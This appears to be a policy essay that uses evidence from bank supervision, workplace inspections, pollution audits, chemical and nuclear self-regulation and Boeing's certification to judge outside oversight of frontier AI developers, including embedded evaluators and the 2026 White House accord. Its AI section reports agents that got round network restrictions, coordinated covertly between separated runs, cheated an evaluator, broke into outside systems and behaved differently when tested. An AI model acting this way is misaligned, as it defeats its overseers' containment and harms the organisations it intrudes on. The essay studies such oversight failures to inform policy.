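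This is the best evidence of crowding out in the banking studies, but it has more than one explanation. A bank that expects the supervisor to push its estimates upwards has less reason to spend money on refining them. Alternatively, the banks may have worked as hard as before, and the ECB's own demands may have made the models less precise. If a supervisor sets a minimum default probability of 0.5%, for example, a model has to give the same estimate for a borrower with a 0.1% risk as for one with a 0.4% risk.

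Evidence from the United States also suggests that distant supervision has drawbacks. Baum and colleagues cite research showing that banks became more likely to fail after their supervisor closed nearby field offices. But Altavilla and colleagues cite research that found American federal supervisors to be systematically tougher than state ones. Together with the German results, this makes it likely that moving supervision further away makes supervisors both stricter and less informed.

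The problem could be worse for AI if a shared body has to rely on national institutes' tests, since an institute might not look very hard for a flaw that would allow foreign governments to block a release. The body could remedy this by employing its own inspectors, but hiring them takes time. The ECB underestimated how many it needed. In March 2015, four months after it began supervising banks, it asked for 117 more permanent staff, according to a European Court of Auditors report that Haselmann and colleagues quote. Apart from their leaders, the teams for its smaller banks consisted mainly of national staff.

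### Risky lending outside the ECB's reach

Banks under the ECB had good reason to give up risky loans, while banks under more lenient supervisors could take them on. Haselmann and colleagues found that, after the change, German banks under the ECB reduced lending to the same firm by about 10% compared with other banks. The cut was larger for risky firms and larger still for new loans. The share of risky firms' borrowing that came from smaller banks rose by about 6%, and smaller banks also took over much of the riskier corporate debt that trades on markets. Total lending in Germany did not fall. Some of the risk left the banking system. Abbassi and colleagues found that non-bank investors bought risky securities that the reviewed banks sold.

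Such shifts also distort the measurements. For example, two banks might each lend €100 million to risky firms. If the ECB takes over supervision of one and that bank cuts its risky lending to €90 million, the other might pick up the business and lend €110 million. A study comparing the two would find a gap of €20 million, even though total risky lending has not changed. Such studies can therefore overstate how much safer the industry as a whole became.

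Baum and colleagues take a more favourable view of the spillover. Banks under national supervisors increased their lending faster in countries where the ECB supervised a larger share of the banking system, especially where bad loans had declined across the system. The researchers think these smaller banks may have benefited from greater stability. That is plausible, but the result concerns how much the banks lent, and the researchers found no clear change in the banks' risk in either direction. The German evidence of a shift towards risky borrowers therefore remains a reason for concern.

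Haselmann and colleagues point out that the shift might be desirable, because governments can wind up a small bank more easily than a giant one. This argument doesn't apply to AI, because the damage a bank can do depends heavily on its size, while a small company with a dangerous enough model could do as much harm as a large one. If a shared body covered only the biggest developers, or only training runs above a fixed amount of computing, the riskiest work might move to companies it did not inspect.

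A bank can also stay under the common supervisor but change its structure. Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth (2019), in *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*, model a bank that expands abroad through either a subsidiary, which is a separate company whose deposits the host country insures, or a branch, which is part of the parent bank and is covered by the home country's deposit insurance. In the model, national supervisors monitor the bank too little because each ignores the benefit to the other country. A common supervisor corrects this, but the additional monitoring makes branches more attractive, which shifts more of the risk to the home country's insurance fund. In some cases, it leads the bank not to expand abroad at all.

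None of the studies of the ECB tests this prediction directly. AI developers would have similar options, and probably more of them. A developer could train its models through a subsidiary in a country outside the agreement, or license a finished model to a partner there. Rules that apply to a model and whoever controls it would be harder to avoid than rules that apply to a particular company.

### How far the comparison reaches

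The most important difference from AI is that banks have a measurable safeguard, which is capital. It appears in a bank's accounts, and a supervisor can order the bank to hold more of it. Banks under the ECB and banks under national supervisors followed the same capital rules throughout, but the ECB enforced them more strictly. Its record is therefore better evidence for combining shared oversight with enforceable commitments than for replacing those commitments with oversight.

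Even measures of bank capital depend on the banks' own estimates, and researchers noticed the optimistic ones because several banks had lent to the same firm. AI developers mostly assess their own models, so their assessments can't be compared in this way. A shared oversight body could make comparison possible by asking several developers to test the same model. Developers would probably object to giving rivals access to their models, but the body could start with models whose weights are already public.

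The ECB also had the advantage of EU law, which binds both banks and national supervisors and which the courts can enforce. It already existed and had a good reputation, and two recent financial crises had shown governments the damage weak supervision could do. Even so, supervision began more than two years after the agreement. The United States and China share no court, and neither has ever let the other help supervise its leading companies. On this point, the European case is a much better guide to what the EU could do about AI within its own market than to an agreement between those two governments.

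Banks also have frequent small losses. The German banks expected about 1.7% of their borrowers to default within a year, so a bank with 10,000 such borrowers would expect about 170 defaults, enough to check whether its model was accurate. A supervisor can learn from these losses and correct its mistakes. AI developers have frequent failures too, such as security breaches and models that exceed their instructions. If developers had to report these, an inspector could learn from them in much the same way.

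Evidence from ordinary times may not carry over to catastrophes, in banking or in AI. The data in these studies end between 2017 and 2021, and in those years the ECB did not face a banking crisis on the scale of 2008. The studies show that banks under a common supervisor chose safer borrowers and looked more stable in ordinary times, which is some reason to expect fewer disasters. Researchers have not yet been able to observe whether the ECB would recognise the next large crisis in time and overrule the governments involved if necessary.

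## Evidence from nuclear power, aviation, factories and chemicals

The ECB is a public inspector with legal powers, so the banking studies can't show how well weaker arrangements work, such as companies inspecting each other or hiring their own auditors. Hazardous industries have tried both. Researchers have mostly measured injuries, pollution or accidents in these industries, and usually have to infer how hard companies tried to improve safety.

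### Random inspections of workplaces

California's workplace safety inspectors choose some of the firms they visit at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, using records from 1996 to 2006. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by about 9%, and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

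The study was not quite a randomised trial. According to the Department of Labor's review, the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the original draw, so they found similar firms in the same industry and region for comparison. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms to visit. The review rates the evidence as moderate, partly because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

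The same researchers later studied a programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, randomly chose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, the workplaces chosen had 3% fewer serious injuries than those not chosen over the year of the inspection and the next three. Inspectors never visited about a fifth of the chosen workplaces. At those they did visit, the reduction was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, so it could be due to chance.

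OSHA also inspected about a quarter of the other workplaces within the next three years, which makes the effect look smaller than it was. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, estimates that each inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The longer period probably explains part of the difference. The paper also calculates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. An AI oversight body with few inspectors would also have to choose where to inspect, but without years of injury records to guide it.

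Even the lower estimate suggests that the inspections were worthwhile. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or $4,250 per serious injury prevented. Most estimates value preventing a work injury at $15,000 to $50,000, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

None of these studies measured what employers spent on safety. But inspectors leave, so a fall in injuries over the following years has to come mainly from what employers and workers do themselves, unless they are reporting fewer of the injuries that happen. The studies are therefore reasonable indirect evidence that inspections increase workplaces' own safety efforts, at least for harms that are frequent enough to measure.

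A rule may achieve much less without inspectors to enforce it. California requires employers to run an injury prevention programme. RAND, a research organisation, found that injuries fell by 20% at workplaces after inspectors cited them for breaking specific parts of this rule, Medical Xpress reports. But RAND found no evidence that the rule had lowered the state's workplace death rate. It concluded that many employers hadn't heard of the requirements, or that the threat of penalties hadn't persuaded them to comply. The 20% figure may be too high, because inspectors may tend to cite employers after an unusually bad year, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway.

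### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average. An auditor who took every measurement would therefore have lost money, and might also have lost the client by reporting high pollution.

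Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
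- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year they paid accurate auditors more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that about 56% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

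About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings. Water pollution fell, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

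Duflo and colleagues measured what came out of the plants, but not what owners spent on reducing it. The plants discharged as much waste water as before, but with less pollution in it, so they had evidently done something to clean it. The study therefore comes closer than the workplace studies to showing a change in effort.

Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was above the limit by less than half. In the two-developer model, this means a plant slightly over the limit could expect to keep almost all its revenue after an honest audit, so it had little reason to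 change. An AI oversight body that blocked only the most dangerous systems might likewise improve those but leave less dangerous, still unsafe systems unchanged.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. But the reported pollution figures jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

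The scheme would be harder to copy for AI. The Gujarat experiment had about 40 audit firms available, and a second engineer can check a pollution reading with standard equipment. But two competent, honest teams could test the same AI model and reach different conclusions, so paying auditors for agreeing with a second team might discourage them from looking for unusual dangers.

### Companies that regulate themselves

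AI developers could also agree on a safety programme and run it themselves, as the American chemical industry did in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside checks and, in the programme's first decade, expelled nobody for failing to comply.

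King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies in the programme polluted more than comparable companies when it began and did not improve any faster afterwards. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at companies outside the programme, but only about 2 points at members.

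Responsible Care may not have made its members worse. When King and Lenox looked for changes within the same company as it joined or left, the difference in members' performance relative to their sector was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. But the study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison group, the programme could easily have seemed to be the cause.

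King and Lenox suggest that the programme made careful and careless companies look alike, so careless ones had more to gain from joining. The companies were protecting their shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion without changing how its members behave.

The study measured emissions, but the programme recorded the practices each company said it had adopted. A company could report progress every year without polluting less than its competitors. A pledge by AI developers to follow a list of safety practices could have the same problem if the developers assessed their own compliance.

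By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to its reply to the research in the Duke Chronicle (2002). King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes rely on the threat of government regulation or pressure from outside groups, along with impartial checks.

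### Nuclear operators and their regulator

American nuclear operators have a much better reputation for regulating themselves. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential panel after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its members share safety methods and criticise one another's plants, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO wrote in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the operators oversee the institute but have given it the authority to press any of them to change.

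A public regulator also backs INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignores its peers' criticism therefore risks losing its revenue. Insurers could add to this pressure by charging badly rated plants more.

King and Lenox cite a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, *Hostages of Each Other*, which credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Nobody can measure how much INPO contributed, because there is no comparable group of American operators outside the institute. Plants also improved for several reasons at once. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), an industry publication from the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the operators' own safety culture and the NRC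 as well as INPO.

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a self-regulator for offshore drilling, modeled on the nuclear industry's, according to NEI Nuclear Notes' *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model* (2011). The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

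Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, all of which would suffer from an accident at one of them. But King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, which made it easier for them to help each other. AI developers compete fiercely, so in a club like INPO they would have reason to withhold safety methods that also improved their products, and to use a rival's bad review against it.

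Governments review each other's nuclear safety too. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each member country submits a report for the others to examine. It covers the country's reactors, its regulator, and the money and staff available for safety. The American regulator, the NRC, wrote *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) with INPO, an organisation of the companies the NRC regulates. Reviewers can criticise a country but can't close its reactors.

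This is a shared body without the power to halt anything, much like the existing international network of AI institutes. Its reports describe the money and staff devoted to safety, but each country writes its own, and the reports can't show whether operators would have spent less without the review. The system may still help by spreading good methods and embarrassing governments that neglect safety. Governments would probably accept something like it for AI long before they accepted foreign inspectors with a veto.

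### When the company's own staff do the inspecting

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the model worldwide. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe. It had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees under a programme that Congress had mandated.

After an 18-month investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so their political opponents might have distributed the blame differently. But the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the Transportation Department's Inspector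 General had supported some of the findings (Shepardson, 2020).

The FAA had the formal authority to refuse certification, but Boeing held much of the real authority, partly because it had information the FAA lacked. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found several cases in which Boeing employees working for the FAA failed to pass on safety information. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside the company but didn't tell the FAA, and Boeing didn't adequately change the design. The committee also criticised Boeing for withholding other information that no rule required it to share, and argued for a duty to disclose it.

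This fits Aghion and Tirole's theory, but a lack of information doesn't explain everything. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). A shared AI body could therefore hire excellent inspectors and still fail if developers or their governments could influence the officials who decide what to do with the inspectors' findings.

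The investigators examined decisions inside the company, so they looked at effort more directly than the researchers in the other cases did. They found extensive cost-cutting and pressure to keep the aircraft on schedule. They attributed this pressure to competition with Airbus, so it isn't evidence that relying on the FAA made Boeing less careful. One failed certification is also too little evidence to judge how often delegation works. Any regulator of a complicated technology relies on the manufacturer's engineers to some extent, and many aircraft certified with their help have not crashed.

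Good Morning America reported that DeFazio called the aircraft "compliant and not safe". An AI model that passed every required test could also be unsafe.

### The conditions under which effort rose

| Case | Who inspects | What a bad finding can lead to | Main evidence | Did companies do more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | Government inspectors | Citations and penalties | Injuries | Probably |
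| Gujarat, new system | Randomly assigned auditors | Closure, mostly for the dirtiest plants | Emissions | Probably, at the dirtiest plants |
| Responsible Care | Each company assesses itself | Offers of help | Emissions | No sign of it |
| INPO | Other operators | Peer pressure, or a report to the regulator | Expert accounts | Perhaps |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other governments | Criticism | National reports | Unknown |
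| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA and Boeing employees | Refusal of certification | Official inquiry | Too little |

The best evidence for independent inspectors comes from Gujarat, because the same audit firms reported differently when someone other than the plant chose and paid them. The Boeing case shows that inspectors need protection from their own managers as well as from the company. Operators inspect each other through INPO, but INPO could call on a regulator that was independent of them all.

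Findings also need to have consequences for the company. Plants in Gujarat responded where the regulator's penalties were severe, while members of Responsible Care, who faced no penalties, did no better than other companies. But the threat of a loss may have little effect if managers think a disaster is unlikely. Boeing had a great deal to lose from a crash, yet it withheld information that could have made the aircraft safer. Findings that hurt a company also encourage it to conceal information, as in the two-developer model, so penalties for withholding information should apply even if nothing goes wrong.

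As with banks, the evidence is weakest for rare disasters such as nuclear accidents and plane crashes, where researchers have to rely largely on expert judgment and inquiries into failures.

Repeated contact between inspector and company seems to matter less than the other two conditions, and it can do harm. In the federal lottery, the benefits of a single inspection seem to have lasted for years. The FAA worked with Boeing continually, and FAA managers came to side with the company against their own experts. An oversight body could rotate its inspectors to prevent this, but rotation is not enough by itself. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still reported what the plants wanted, because the next plant would also be choosing and paying them.

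## What AI developers have done under outside scrutiny

No study found so far isolates the effect of outside oversight on frontier AI developers' own safety effort. Researchers who studied banks and factories could compare inspected companies with similar uninspected ones, but there are few frontier AI developers, and they react to each other. In 2026, incidents, investigations, pledges and new evaluators also followed one another within months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six oversight arrangements, from the rules on sentencing software to AI developers' voluntary commitments. Oversight looked weaker where the systems were more capable, but Rost could not tell whether capability was the cause or whether those arrangements happened to be badly designed.

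A developer may increase or reduce its safety work because of an outside authority, an incident, competition or concern for its reputation. Developers' conduct is still informative, because the order of events can rule out some of these explanations.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

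Competition best explains the change, since the new condition is about rivals. Nobody outside the company could hold it to the old pledge, so it could rewrite the pledge and face only some criticism.

The new policy put more emphasis on disclosure through published Risk Reports. METR reviewed the February 2026 report's claims about AI automating research. It had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic therefore kept more freedom to proceed while letting an outsider see more of its reasoning. None of this shows whether the company spent more or less on safety.

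### What testing before release changed

Government institutes were testing models well before 2026. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private testers such as METR and Apollo Research. It gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, and the clearest public examples are repairs to its products. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that US government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed both within one business day.

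The testers could not have forced OpenAI to fix the flaw, but the company had a commercial reason to act as soon as it knew, because an attacker who hijacks a customer's agent harms the customer. This is evidence that developers fix flaws that outsiders find, at least when the fix is easy and the flaw would hurt sales. It doesn't show whether OpenAI searched less thoroughly beforehand because it expected the institute to search too.

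Tests of a nearly finished product also come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example whether its monitors cover every use. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test may not be typical.

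### The incidents and the disputes over containment

The break-in at Hugging Face came at the end of a series of events. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of a brief by the UN scientific panel, between May and July agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents were using, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

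After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can see that a developer did extra safety work and roughly when it started. A rival's incident seems to have prompted the search. Anthropic presumably had most of the transcripts already and could have looked sooner. It may also have wanted to protect its reputation, which would have suffered much more if somebody else had found the incidents first.

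OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during tests run by outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. The tests ran without the usual filters against cyber misuse. Irregular, a security contractor, had intended to isolate its tests from the internet.

OpenAI fairly stressed that these conditions did not reflect ordinary use of its models, but someone still has to contain a model whose safeguards are off. The developer knows most about what the model can do and the tester controls the environment, so each can blame the other after a failure. As in Laufer and colleagues' model, placing a duty on only one of them could lead the other to do less. An agreement could make the tester responsible for the network and require the developer to warn the tester about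 the model's abilities and monitor what the model does. A shared oversight body would need similar terms, since its own tests could cause the kind of incident it is supposed to prevent.

The argument about Hugging Face is simpler because OpenAI ran that exercise itself. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, says the company's employees decided how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume after a partial repair. It also says state attorneys general had already obtained commitments from OpenAI covering such decisions. If so, an outside authority had some power over OpenAI before the incident and did not prevent it, though holding a company's commitments is very different from having inspectors on site.

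### Pauses and departures

The incidents led both companies to accept delays, which outsiders can see more easily than most safety investment. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was one. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the pause to an agent that got past network restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October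 release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Neither company appears to have acted on a regulator's order, and competition would have pushed both to continue, so the incidents themselves are the best explanation for their decisions. But the threat of government action may have contributed to them. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the whole industry. A company that pauses voluntarily may hope to avoid stricter rules. The shelved model is also a counterexample to the fear that a company will always release a system it has paid to build.

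Staff moves are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, stayed but said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident.

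A few departures don't establish that either company reduced its effort, and companies dismiss people for many reasons. The departures still matter for oversight because inspectors rely on employees who know where to look, and those employees may say less if they think helping could endanger their jobs.

### The pledge to let evaluators in

On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow its pace and promised third-party evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. No law required either promise, and both came after the summer's incidents had alarmed the public. Altman's quick agreement suggests that competition can also strengthen safety measures, since neither company would want to look less open than its rival. In February the same rivalry had led Anthropic to weaken its pledge to pause, perhaps because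 a developer loses much more of its lead by stopping work than by letting evaluators in.

Negotiating the terms took longer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. In September, evaluators had published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. The letter might explain the change, but the article cannot, because Reuters had not yet published it.

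A week later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors.

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks across the company, with six staff and access close to that of internal risk teams | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
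| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developer's control, with six staff for four months | Two reports, after redaction of confidential material |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Findings, after redaction |
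| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Findings, after redaction |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons as the work goes on |

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic withheld.

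OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are tighter. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff the company hasn't approved. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, though it may satisfy the weaker promise OpenAI made at the White House.

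Apollo's terms limit what it can publish from employees. If an employee says that a test was rushed, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused and how that limits the conclusions. This compromise doesn't make the employee's knowledge public, but a long list of refusals would itself be informative.

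Evaluators who depend on an invitation may also hold back. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A body with a legal right to enter would not have this worry, because it would not need an invitation.

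The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thinks Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, because large banks have teams of resident examiners backed by decades of practice.

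Embedded evaluators mainly raise the chance that somebody finds a flaw, which is the detection rate in the two-developer model. It is still unknown whether developers respond by increasing or reducing their own effort. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the company remains responsible for the safety of its models. Goodfire's work would be a good place to look for crowding out, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI could come to rely on it instead of hiring more researchers. Transluce, by contrast, will report on how good OpenAI's tests are, which gives OpenAI a reason to improve them.

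### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Donald Trump. It commits the companies to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from entering other systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
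- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

Trump's AI accord is not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no agreed testing method. The companies will develop standards themselves at regular meetings. Basu (2026) sums up part of the message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

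The accord resembles the early, apparently ineffective form of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, but adds outside evaluators. A company still faces no penalty for hiring a weak evaluator or ignoring a good one.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators 17 days before the accord, so it cannot explain those promises. It may have helped keep OpenAI to part of its promise, since the company cited the accord when it announced its four assessors. The other four signatories will be a better test of its effect. If they give evaluators real access and publish the results, the accord will probably deserve some of the credit.

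Outside bodies that can impose penalties are now involved too. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. The suit will also make it harder to explain any improvement at OpenAI from now on, which could be a response to the evaluators, the accord or the suit itself.

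### Who should choose the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators, and Anthropic is paying one of them. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. The evaluators' open letter states that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

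Some lawmakers want to write private auditing into law. Under their proposals, the state would set safety goals and license independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that also report to federal officials. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

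AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that refuses to certify a developer risks losing its business to a more lenient competitor. The article proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurer judging the risk also pays if it judges wrongly.

Ball (2025) defends licensed verifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that one central regulator would adapt too slowly, whereas several private bodies could try different technical standards and compete on cost and method. The government would authorise and supervise these bodies, and the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that did would have to meet a heightened standard of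 care and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

That protection can reduce a developer's effort on safety, as the two-developer model illustrates. Suppose it halves a developer's loss from an undetected flaw, from 2 to 1, and the verifier finds half of all flaws. If the developer keeps 90% of its revenue after a flaw is found, its effort falls from 0.125 to 0.075. If it keeps nothing, its effort falls from 0.35 to 0.30. Protection from lawsuits therefore reduces effort by a much smaller proportion when the verifier is strict, but the critics doubt that a verifier chosen by the developer would be strict.

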